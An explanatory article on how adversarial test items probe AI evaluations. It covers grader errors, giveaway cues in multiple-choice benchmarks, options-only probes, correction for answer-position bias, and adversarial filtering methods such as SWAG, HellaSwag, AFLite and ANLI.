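# Adversarial test items for AI evaluations: boundary cases, shortcut cues and format attacks

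## What adversarial test items are and what they test

An adversarial test item is a question or task that the designer of an evaluation makes hard on purpose to find out whether the evaluation measures what it claims to measure. In an evaluation, an AI model responds to a set of items and receives a score, which people treat as a measure of some ability, such as mathematical reasoning or skill at repairing software. These scores can affect important decisions. OpenAI, for example, uses evaluation results in decisions about deployment and safety, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

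A model can score high on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure, or score low despite having it. If the test's writers tended to make the correct option the longest, a model can score high by picking the longest option every time. Another model might answer correctly but lose points because the scoring code could not read its units. The score alone does not reveal either fault. Both faults weaken the test's construct validity, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, defines as "whether an evaluation measures the concept it purports to measure".

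### From item to score

An item is one test case, made up of a question or task and whatever the evaluation needs to score a response. Usually that includes a key, the answer that the designers mark as correct. A multiple-choice item also has wrong options, called distractors. The model's response may run to pages of working with the answer near the end, so the evaluation needs an extraction rule, the part of the scoring code that finds the answer, for instance by taking whatever follows the words "final answer". A grader turns the extracted answer into a verdict, and the score summarizes the verdicts over all the items, most simply as a percentage correct.

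Other names for these parts are common. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a "task" and each attempt at it a "trial". Designers often run the same item several times because a model's output varies from run to run.

The order matters because an early mistake carries into the later steps. If the extraction rule picks the wrong number out of a correct response, even a flawless grader will reject that number, and the score will include an error the model never made.

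Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of grading errors, sort automatic graders into three kinds:

- An answer checker compares the extracted answer with a reference answer. It first puts both into a standard form and then applies text rules, a numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. Some answer checkers are themselves trained models, and papers often call them verifiers.
- A test suite runs the response. If the item asks for a program, the suite executes the program on prepared inputs and checks what comes out.
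- A judge is a language model that reads the response and either scores it alone or picks the better of two.

People grade as well, but they are slow and expensive, and one of their main uses is to check the automatic graders.

Any grader can err in two directions. A false positive is a wrong response that the grader accepts. A false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi write ρ⁺ for the share of wrong responses that a grader accepts and ρ⁻ for the share of correct responses that it rejects. It follows that if a model truly gets a fraction *a* of the items right, the evaluation will on average report

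score = *a*(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − *a*)ρ⁺

The total score is a poor place to look for a grader's faults because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. Suppose a model gets 60% of the items right, and the grader rejects 10% of the correct responses and accepts 15% of the wrong ones. The reported score is 54% plus 6%, or 60%, which is exactly right even though 12% of the grader's verdicts were wrong. With the same error rates, the errors would not fully cancel for a better or worse model.

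Gupta and Joshi find that answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while test suites and judges tend to accept wrong ones, though they add that what a grader checks and who built it matter more than its kind. For example, a checker with hand-written rules may reject "180 minutes" when the answer key is "3 hours" (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *From Accuracy to Robustness*). *SWE-ABS* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of software repairs, points out that passing the tests is necessary for a repair to be correct but not sufficient. Test suites can also be too strict. When OpenAI audited another such benchmark, it found tests that required details the instructions had never mentioned and, in other tasks, tests that accepted incomplete repairs.

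What counts as an error depends on what the test's designers choose to measure. A right answer that the model reached through bad steps is a false positive if they want to measure sound reasoning, but correct if they only care about the final answer.

### Two targets: the model and the grader

Some adversarial items target the model taking the test. Jia and Liang (2017) described this idea early on in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They took questions about short paragraphs, added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it, and checked whether the model still found the right answer. They required that the new item stay close to the original and that a person reading it still judge the key to be correct. If the key were no longer correct, a wrong answer would not be evidence about the model, because the item might be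 at fault.

Other items test the grader. The designers supply both the question and the response, already know the correct verdict, and check whether the grader returns it. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tests LLM judges on pairs of outputs in which the more polished one often fails to follow the instruction. *SWE-ABS* does the same for test suites, using plausible but incorrect repairs.

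It is useful to distinguish items that test the model from items that test the grader, because failures on them need different remedies. A model that fails a sound item has a weakness, but if a grader fails one, every score that depends on that grader is open to question, and training a better model will not help.

"Adversarial" has a more familiar use in AI safety, where it describes prompts that try to get harmful output from a model, such as instructions for making a weapon. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science classes the use of such prompts as red-team testing, which probes AI systems for vulnerabilities, and excludes it from its guidance on automated evaluations. The adversarial items discussed here can have entirely harmless content. If a judge decides whether the output in a red-team test was harmful, these items can test the judge.

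### Edits that should and should not change the verdict

Designers often make an adversarial item by slightly changing an ordinary one. A sound evaluation keeps the same verdict after a meaning-preserving edit and reverses it after a meaning-changing edit.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed this scheme from software engineering, where "metamorphic" tests check how a program's output changes when its input does. One of their tasks was to decide whether two questions have the same meaning, as "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" do. Replacing "England" with "Turkey" in one question should change the verdict, but replacing it in both should not. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, apply the same logic to judges.

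The method has the advantage that it can work without an answer key, because it compares a grader's two verdicts with each other. But it can't detect an error that the grader makes both times, such as wrongly accepting a response before and after a change of wording.

Using only one kind of edit is also risky. If every edit preserves meaning, a grader that accepts everything will pass, because its verdict never changes. If every edit changes meaning, so will a grader that reverses its verdict at any change of wording. Jia and Liang call the corresponding weaknesses in models overstability (missing changes that matter) and oversensitivity (reacting to changes that don't).

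In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an edit has changed a text's meaning. Jia and Liang avoided paraphrase, which seems the natural way to edit text while preserving its meaning, because they held that most edits to a sentence do change it. Sometimes designers want the meaning to change. A boundary item sits just on one side of the line between two verdicts, so a small change would make the other verdict correct.

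### A worked example: the ball at its highest point

In an invented example, an item reads, "Someone throws a ball straight up. Ignoring air resistance, what is the ball's acceleration at its highest point?" The correct answer is 9.8 m/s² downward, because gravity acts on the ball throughout its flight, including the instant at the top when its velocity is zero. To test the grader, the designers write four responses.

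| Version | Response | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "9.8 m/s² downward." | Accept |
| Near-miss answer | "Zero, because it has stopped." | Reject |
| The same wrong answer, longer, more confident and placed first | "At its highest point the ball has come to a complete stop. An object that has stopped is not accelerating. The acceleration at that instant is therefore, without any doubt, exactly zero." | Reject |
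| Correct answer in another form | "9.80 m s^-2, down." | Accept |

The plain correct answer is the control. If a grader rejects it, something basic is broken, and the other three verdicts mean little.

A near-miss answer is a wrong answer that differs from a correct one by a single subtle error or misconception. This one is tempting because it is half true. The ball has stopped for an instant, but the response wrongly infers zero acceleration from zero velocity. Wittmann and Hawkins, in *New ways of investigating the canonical coin toss acceleration problem*, report that students frequently make this mistake about a tossed coin, and *Enhancing Physics Learning with ChatGPT, Bing Chat, and Bard as Agents-to-Think-With* (2023) records Google's chatbot Bard making it about a teddy bear. The response tests whether a judge without the answer key has enough physics knowledge to catch the error.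 An answer checker with the key can easily reject it, since 0 is not 9.8. If the designers use the same sentence as a distractor in a multiple-choice version of the item, it tests the model taking the exam instead.

The longer wrong answer contains no more physics than the short one. It has more words and a more confident tone, and it comes before the correct answer, which matters when a judge picks the better of two. Length, tone and position are cues, meaning features that may predict the right verdict but aren't the ability under test. If a judge prefers the correct answer to the short wrong one, but prefers the long wrong one to the correct answer, a cue has changed its preference. It's impossible to tell from this response which cue was responsible, because three changed at once. The designers would have to vary them separately, and the easiest way to start is to swap the order of the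 two responses.

"9.80 m s^-2, down" is a format item, with ordinary content in a form that the scoring code may misread. A checker that compares text character by character rejects this correct answer because it has an extra zero, an unfamiliar way of writing the unit, and "down" instead of "downward". Anthropic describes a real grader that penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Comparing only the numbers would fix the false negative but introduce a false positive, because the checker would also accept "9.80 m s^-2, up", which is wrong. The correct score also depends on the item's wording. If the question required exactly two significant figures, "9.80" would no longer be a harmless variant of "9.8".

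### Why ordinary items do not show these faults

On ordinary items, shortcut cues usually accompany correct answers. Someone who knows the answer will often explain it at greater length and more confidently than someone who is guessing, and most responses are in roughly the format the scoring code expects. A judge that always picked the longer response would agree with a careful human much of the time.

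If the longer response is better in 85 of 100 pairs (invented numbers again), the judge that only looks at length scores 85%. Adding a thousand more pairs with the same split would make that figure more precise but wouldn't show how the judge arrived at it. Only the other 15 pairs, where the shorter response is better, can show that. The length-only judge gets all of them wrong, while a judge that understands the content has no particular reason to. Evaluators create adversarial items to get enough of these pairs to measure how a judge does on them.

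*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same argument with a toy example, in which a neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the moons are smaller than the stars and appear in different places from them. So at least three rules work: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by location. As long as the test pictures resemble the training pictures, all three rules score well and the test can't distinguish between them. The pixel-counting rule would fail on test pictures with objects of random size. The network had in fact learned to go by location, which is a shortcut, a way to score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

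Adversarial items are unrepresentative because of the same selection that makes them informative. The length-only judge scores zero on the 15 hard pairs and 85% on all 100 pairs, and neither score can replace the other. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues built a set of natural pairs as well as an adversarial set.

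## Cues that give the answer away in multiple-choice tests, from exam research onward

Exam researchers studied giveaway cues decades before anyone gave language models multiple-choice tests. In 1951 the psychologist Robert Thorndike wrote that "a keen eye for secondary and extraneous cues" helps on many tests, particularly badly constructed ones. The most quoted definition of this skill, called test-wiseness, comes from Millman, Bishop and Ebel, who in 1965 described it as a person's capacity to use the characteristics and format of the test or the testing situation to get a high score. They considered it logically independent of knowledge of the subject.

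Yang (2000), in *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English*, reproduces their taxonomy. Part of it is general exam strategy, such as budgeting time and checking answers. Another part lists habits of test writers that set the key apart from the distractors. A writer may make the key longer, qualify it more carefully, put it in the middle of the list or make it one of a pair of opposites. Writers probably make the key longer because it has to be strictly true, which often takes an extra clause, while a distractor only has to be wrong.

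A subtler cue comes from the way people invent distractors. One item, which Yang takes from a 1982 study by Smith, had the options "before breakfast", "on a full stomach", "with meals" and "before going to bed". Two of these concern the time of day and three concern food. Only the key, "before breakfast", concerns both. When a writer makes each distractor by keeping one aspect of the key and changing another, the key ends up having the most in common with the other options. Smith showed adults the options without the question, and they picked the key more often than chance.

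Rules for writing test items put this research into practice. *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) checked 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews. The guidelines on clues warn against words such as "always" and "never", options that repeat the question's wording or don't fit its grammar, absurd options, and a correct answer that stands out. NCCPA (2021), which certifies physician assistants in the United States, advises its item writers to move some detail from the correct answer into the question when the correct answer is the longest option.

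Many tests don't follow the rules. Carter (1986), in *Test-Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, found that seventh-graders were quite good at using such clues, while their teachers seemed unaware that they were supplying them. Professional test makers supply them too. Yang had two judges look for cues in a practice version of the Test of English as a Foreign Language, then checked their findings against the answers of 390 Chinese candidates. Between 48% and 64% of the items in the listening and reading parts were susceptible to test-wiseness.

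### Seeing only half of each item

In 2018 two research groups found the same fault in datasets for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The hypothesis alone should reveal little about the right label, because the same hypothesis can follow from one premise and contradict another.

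Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 67% of the test items in SNLI, a widely used dataset, compared with 34% for a baseline that always chose the most common label. On MultiNLI, which extended SNLI to more kinds of text, the classifier scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the same baseline.

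The cues came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the items. Each worker received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. One worker contradicted a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks", and negation became a sign of contradiction. For neutral hypotheses, workers often added a purpose, such as the woman providing for her family. For entailed hypotheses, they tended to drop details, which made these hypotheses shorter. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. In their example, two dogs running through a field became "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were later among the words most strongly associated with entailment.

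Each of these items is correct on its own. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, the fault lies in the distribution of the items, so a reviewer who checks the items and their labels one at a time could approve them all.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six, their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, for which people had been asked to write hypotheses. But on a dataset that other researchers had converted automatically from older annotations, the model scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. Poliak and colleagues proposed that anyone who releases such a dataset should report a hypothesis-only baseline with it.

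A half-input baseline can show that a shortcut exists, but not whether a model that sees the whole item uses it. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had got them right, then tested three models on both groups, giving them the whole of each item. The best model scored 93.4% on the SNLI items the classifier had got right and 72.7% on those it had got wrong. The cues probably accounted for part of the difference, though items without a helpful cue may also be harder for other reasons. Still, 72.7% is far higher than the model could have scored on the second group by following the classifier's cues.

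### The options-only probe

The equivalent for multiple-choice items is the options-only probe, in which the evaluator hides the question and asks the model to choose from the options alone. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, and always choosing the position where the correct answer appears most often may score slightly more.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) applied the probe to language models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer, and larger models tended to score higher. The 2018 classifiers had learned the habits of a dataset's writers by training on that dataset, but these models needed no such training. Evaluators could therefore no longer assume that a cue was harmless because a model hadn't been trained on the dataset.

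Options-only scores have risen since. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks, and every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the items in ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, correctly without seeing the questions. Letting the models reason at length before answering improved options-only accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 of 36 when the models could see the question.

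### Shortcut or skill?

Researchers disagree about what such a score means. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) treats it as evidence of shortcuts and argues that these shortcuts come from a fundamental limitation of asking a model to choose among given answers. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger reply that a model can also succeed by working out what the question must have been, and that this takes skill.

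Their example of a poor strategy is picking 1.5 from a list of numbers because it looks the "messiest". To find out how common such strategies are, they read 180 options-only reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before it answers, from three models on ARC. Some traces relied on shallow cues, but more often the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out options that were false in themselves, noticed what several options had in common, or guessed the missing question and answered it. The guessed question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time when the model then chose the right option, and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one.

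The evidence has two weak points. First, a written trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The traces passed three checks (for example, GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the trace more than 90% of the time), but Balepur, Desai and Rudinger still treat them as soft evidence. Second, the models may have seen the items in training. No guessed question matched the original word for word, which makes verbatim recall less likely but doesn't rule out a less exact memory.

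Exam researchers had a similar debate about students. Millman, Bishop and Ebel had distinguished test-wiseness from knowledge of the subject, but Rogers and Bateson questioned that distinction in 1991. According to Yang, they found that students need partial knowledge of the subject to use the cues effectively. For example, a student needs to know some chemistry to rule out two options because their chemistry is wrong.

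The dispute is largely about what the test's users want to learn. When a model solves an item by reconstructing the question, its answer gives them some evidence of how much science it knows, but very little about whether it understands the question in front of it. A score that mixes these successes with those that come from understanding the question is no help for either purpose, so it is worth separating the two.

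*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tries to distinguish shortcuts from answers that models reach by inferring the question. Three strong models answer each item from the options alone and then guess the question, and a judge decides whether the guess means the same as the real question. The tool reports a shortcut only if the models choose the correct answer and the guess is wrong. Suppose the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling and choose the can because it is the only item that people can recycle.

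On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the models chose the key from the options alone on 83% of items, but the tool found shortcuts in only 6%. On SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations, it found them in 23%. The best judge matched a researcher's hand labels on 82% of the labelled items, while a judge that never reported a shortcut would have matched them on 64%.

The 6% may be too low. BenchMarker also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items on the web, and a model that has memorized an item can recall the question, which the tool would count as inferring it. A model could also choose an option because of a shallow cue and then guess the question correctly.

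Shortcuts had little effect on ordinary scores in the same study. When Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues removed the items with shortcuts from 12 benchmarks, the ranking of ten models did not change. Removing items that broke at least two of 19 item-writing rules moved some models by two places, a bigger shift than removing items at random. On average, models scored 75% on these rule-breaking items and 84% on the rest. Badly written items may therefore distort these benchmarks more than guessable ones do, mostly by making models fail for reasons unrelated to the ability under test.

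### Correcting for a position habit

A model can also beat chance in the options-only probe without reading the options. Suppose it chooses A 70% of the time and each of the other three positions 10% of the time, whatever the options say, and the key is at A in 40% of items. Multiplying the model's rate for each position by the share of keys there and adding the results gives an expected score of 34% (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), compared with 25% by chance.

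| Position | Model's rate of choosing it | Share of keys there | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

With no knowledge, the model scores 0.34, well above 0.25. Ovcharov (2026) reports a real case in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.292 on a Ukrainian judicial exam with the questions hidden. It answered A on 92% of the items, which alone would have given it a score of 0.287.

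Ovcharov removes the effect by running every item four times, with the key in a different position each time. Let *q*ⱼ be the rate at which the model chooses position *j*. If its choice doesn't depend on what the options say, its accuracy with the key in position *j* is simply *q*ⱼ, because it is right exactly when it happens to choose that position. The model always chooses one of the four positions, so the four accuracies must add up to one:

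*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ + *q*₄ = 1

Their mean is therefore 0.25, however uneven the model's preferences. The model in the table, for example, would score 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. If a model's mean is above 0.25 by more than sampling error, its answers must depend partly on the content of the options.

A model can strongly favor one answer position and still use cues in the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.122 when the correct answer came first but 0.650 when it came last. Its mean accuracy across the four positions was 0.357, above the 0.25 expected by chance, so the options contained cues to the answer.

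A correction that takes less compute is to run each item once and subtract the score that the model's habit would earn, as in the table. This slightly understates what a good model gets from the options, because its correct choices follow the keys and so look like part of the habit. A model that chose the key every time in a test with this distribution of keys would have a habit score of 0.28, leaving 0.72 above habit. With forced positions, it would score 0.75 above chance.

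Examples in a prompt can also lead a model to favor one answer position. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, made 1,000 four-option items from random words, with randomly chosen keys, so that no model should score much above 25%. They put five answered examples in the prompt and moved the keys of the examples and test items together from one position to another. Some models scored above 95%, and the pattern of the earlier answers appeared in the reasoning of a few.

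### Remedies and their costs

Shuffling the options is the easiest remedy, and it keeps test-takers from gaining by favoring one position when correct answers cluster there. But it doesn't remove cues in the options themselves, such as the correct option being the longest. It also conflicts with the item-writing rule that numerical options should be in order.

Nowak and colleagues replace the letters with identical dashes and ask the model to write out its chosen answer in full. A second model then finds the option closest in meaning. Across 13 models and five benchmarks, this method reduced the variation in accuracy between option orders to about a third of its original size and used 3% more computation. Some models still scored around 50% on the random-word items, so part of the bias remained without the letters.

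Making the options alike deals with content cues directly. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger describe an item that asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, the engine, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. This was a single item. Repairing a whole benchmark this way takes a lot of work, and language models can't yet do it reliably. When Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues asked three models to correct the writing faults in TruthfulQA items, the share of items with two or more faults fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new fault.

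Some items avoid the problem because their options mean nothing without the question. In LEXam, a benchmark of law exams, the question lists several numbered statements and the options are combinations such as "i and iii". Ovcharov found that models did no better than chance on LEXam when given only the options. This format only suits questions that can sensibly list statements.

Adding options lowers the reward for guessing. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one misspelled or wrongly spaced sentence in a list of Korean sentences. Going from four sentences to 100 reduced chance from 25% to 1%. With the harder set of distractors, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 99% to 86%, while EXAONE 4.0, a Korean model, fell from 81% to 14%. To compare tests with different numbers of options, Lee and Son rescale accuracy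 *A* on *N* options so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

(*A* − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*)

On this scale EXAONE still fell from 0.75 to 0.13, so the loss of lucky guesses explains only a little of the drop. The weaker models also defaulted to early positions. HyperCLOVA X, another Korean model, chose one of the first ten sentences about 53 percentage points more often than the correct answer was among them.

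However, such a fall doesn't prove that a model was using shortcuts with four options. A model that wrongly flags 2% of correct sentences as containing an error would rarely flag any of three distractors, but it would flag about two of 99. The experiment also used only 30 target sentences, in a task where almost any correct sentence can serve as a distractor. Good distractors are harder to find for other tasks. MMLU-Pro expanded the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU from four options to ten with distractors written by a language model, and BenchMarker found that the share of items with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one item, the correct answer was "zero" and a new distractor, "does not change", meant the same thing.

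Answer pooling gives each question more options without requiring anyone to write new ones. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combines the options from several questions about the same passage, image or topic into one list and asks the model to match each question to its answer, using each option at most once. With *N* questions and *M* pooled options, the probability of guessing every answer correctly is (*M* − *N*)!/*M*!. For five questions with four options each, this is 1 in 1,860,480, compared with 1 in 1,024 when the questions are asked separately.

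Pooling adds distractors written for other questions, so it should lower the accuracy of a model that relied on eliminating three weak distractors, but not of one that recognizes the right answer. Eltahir and colleagues call the loss in accuracy the elimination credit. On QuALITY, a test of long-passage reading, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The longer list did not cause these losses, because every text model did at least as well as on the ordinary test when the researchers filled the pool with correct answers to questions about other passages instead of distractors.

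Pooling requires a benchmark with several questions on the same material, and it fails if an option written for one question also correctly answers another. Eltahir and colleagues used three models to look for such cases. Pooling also leaves some content cues in place. On QuALITY, models kept on average about half of their pooled accuracy without the passage.

The most thorough remedy is to remove the options. In answer matching, the model sees only the question and writes its own answer, which a language model then checks against a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that multiple-choice scores align poorly with human grading, and so does grading by a language model without a reference answer. It also reports that several models change rank significantly under answer matching. But some questions need their options. "Which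 of these would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction?" has one right answer when the options are four kitchen objects, but hundreds when there are no options. Answer matching also loses the main advantage of multiple choice, which is that a program can grade it by comparing letters. The language model that replaces this program can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones.

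## Keeping only the items a model gets wrong, from 2018

If a model can answer an item without reading the question, the simplest remedy is to discard the item. Adversarial filtering does this systematically. Designers run a chosen model, called the adversary model, on a large set of candidates and keep only those it gets wrong. They can filter whole items or just the distractors, and they can also ask people to write new items until the model gets one wrong.

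The method is appealing because nobody has to know the cues in advance. If a cue helps the adversary, the method tends to remove the items that contain it. But it also removes items the adversary solves through real ability, and it keeps items where the adversary is right and the answer key is wrong. Most objections to the method start from one of these two facts.

### SWAG and its machine-written distractors

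*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method with a test of common sense about physical situations. Each item gives a video caption and the first words of the next caption, and the model must choose the most likely of four endings. In one item, a woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano. The correct ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", while one wrong ending has her sitting on a bench as her sister plays with a doll.

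The keys needed no writing, because the real next caption supplied them. The distractors were harder to get. Research on natural language inference had just shown that people leave cues when they write wrong answers, so Zellers and colleagues had a language model write them. That risked replacing human habits with machine habits, and the filter's job was to remove any distractor whose style gave it away. It works like this:

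1. Have the language model write 1,023 different endings for each context, and assign nine of them as provisional distractors.
2. Split the contexts at random into a training part (80%) and a test part (20%). On the training part, train a classifier to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the test part, find the distractors that the classifier rates below the real ending. For each context, replace two of these easy distractors with endings from the pool that the classifier rates higher.
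4. Repeat with a new random split until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The classifier combined four simple models that looked at features such as length and word choice. Zellers and colleagues chose models that detect style rather than meaning, since style shouldn't reveal what happens next in a video. The models' combined accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. Crowd workers then read the real ending alongside five of the surviving distractors, and the researchers dropped any distractor that a worker ranked best or called gibberish.

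The resulting dataset had 113,000 items. People answered 88% correctly, and the best models of the time answered less than 60% correctly. Zellers and colleagues expected that other researchers could use the same filter to keep future datasets reliable.

SWAG appeared in August 2018. In October, *BERT* (2018) presented a language model of the same name, which its developers trained on a large body of general text and then adapted to particular tasks. The model scored 86.3% on SWAG, roughly level with people. One human expert had scored 85.0% and five annotators together 88.0%, both on a sample of only 100 items.

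### Why SWAG fell, and the attempt to rebuild it

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) altered SWAG items to find out what BERT had learned. In these tests, BERT scored 86.7% on whole items, 74.8% when it saw only the endings, and 60.4% when the words within each ending were also shuffled. Even the lowest score was better than the strongest earlier model's score on intact items. So for most items, BERT needed neither the context nor the word order to find the human-written ending.

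A stronger filter alone would not have made SWAG hard for BERT. When the researchers filtered the original generator's endings again with BERT as the adversary, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. A filter can only choose among the candidates it has, and the old generator's endings were too easy for BERT to recognize. The same procedure brought BERT's accuracy below 30% when the endings came from GPT, a better language model.

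HellaSwag used GPT to write the distractors and BERT to filter them. It also used longer texts, many from the how-to website WikiHow, because a machine has more chances to write something absurd in two sentences than in one phrase. People answered 95.6% of the items correctly and BERT 47.3%. Other models did worse than BERT, even though the distractors had been selected using BERT. For example, a model that had scored 59% on SWAG scored 33% on HellaSwag. This is some of the best evidence for the method, since it suggests that a set built against one model can be hard for other models of the same period.

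Zellers and colleagues concluded that whenever models solve one version of a benchmark, researchers should build the next with the best generator and filter available. One of their experiments showed why a single version might not last. On WikiHow items that no person had checked, BERT-Large scored about 41% when the items were filtered with BERT-Large itself, but 63% when they were filtered with BERT-Base, a model about a third of its size.

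### AFLite: removing the predictable items

SWAG's filter needs a machine that can generate many wrong answers, so it doesn't help with a dataset that people have already written. AFLite, which Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced in *WinoGrande*, removes whole items instead. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a word refers to. In the classic example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too large, and the test-taker has to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 items in this style, of which 53,000 passed a check by three other workers.

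The researchers used 6,000 of these items to adapt RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and then discarded them. RoBERTa turned each of the remaining 47,000 items into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text. In every round of filtering, the researchers trained 64 simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random sample of 10,000 items, and had each classifier predict the answers to the items outside its sample. Each item then received a score:

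predictability = correct predictions ÷ all predictions for that item

In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers would make a prediction for any given item. If 40 of them were right, the item's predictability would be 0.8. The researchers removed the 500 most predictable items in each round, provided they scored at least 0.75, and stopped when fewer than 500 qualified. They kept 12,282 items.

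One removed item described a monkey who loved to play with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". A model can answer it by matching the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey loved. No single word reveals the answer, so a filter that counts words would probably miss the pattern. On the finished test, people scored 94% and the best model scored 79.1%.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) gave AFLite a theoretical basis in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. The ideal filter would search every sufficiently large subset of a dataset for the one whose answers are hardest to predict from a chosen set of features. There are too many subsets to search, so AFLite approximates this by removing the most predictable items in batches. They then applied it to SNLI, the inference dataset in which a classifier had correctly predicted many labels from the hypothesis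 alone.

| Test-taker | Original SNLI | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, whole item | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The fall in the hypothesis-only score shows that AFLite removed many of the known cues even though nobody had specified them. Training on less data explains little of RoBERTa's 30-point loss, because a RoBERTa model trained on an equally small random sample scored 88.3%. Filtering the training data also improved results on one part of HANS, a test that catches models relying on shared words and phrases. A model trained on a more lightly filtered SNLI scored 46.3% there, compared with 28.2% for a model trained on all of SNLI. That gain would be surprising if the filter had removed only items that were easy for legitimate reasons.

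But people's scores fell by ten points too. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may discard items that are simply easy. The lower human score could also mean that the filter kept items with doubtful answer keys.

### People who write items until a model fails

A person can write the items in place of the generator. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) collected its dataset, usually called ANLI, in three rounds. Each writer received a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would label wrongly. After each round, the researchers trained a new model and set aside a new test set. The first round used BERT, and the later rounds used groups of RoBERTa models trained on the earlier rounds' items.

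Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this process into a public web platform, *Dynabench*. It started with four tasks: inference, question answering, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. Writers saw the model's response at once and could try again, and other people checked the items that fooled it. At the time, models that scored above 90% on SNLI could not exceed 50% on ANLI's later rounds. The researchers hoped that the benchmark would change as models improved and so never become too easy.

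It took a lot of work to keep finding items that models got wrong. In ANLI's later rounds, fewer than one in ten attempts produced a confirmed model error. An ANLI item cost about a dollar to write and check, compared with roughly 50 cents for SNLI. In the positive-or-negative task, people who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than people who started from scratch.

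### Does a harder test measure better?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that finding items on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. They accept the complaint that led to adversarial filtering, that models were getting near-perfect scores without having the ability the tests were meant to measure. But they want designers to repair the tests directly by covering the task better, making the answer keys more reliable and adding more items.

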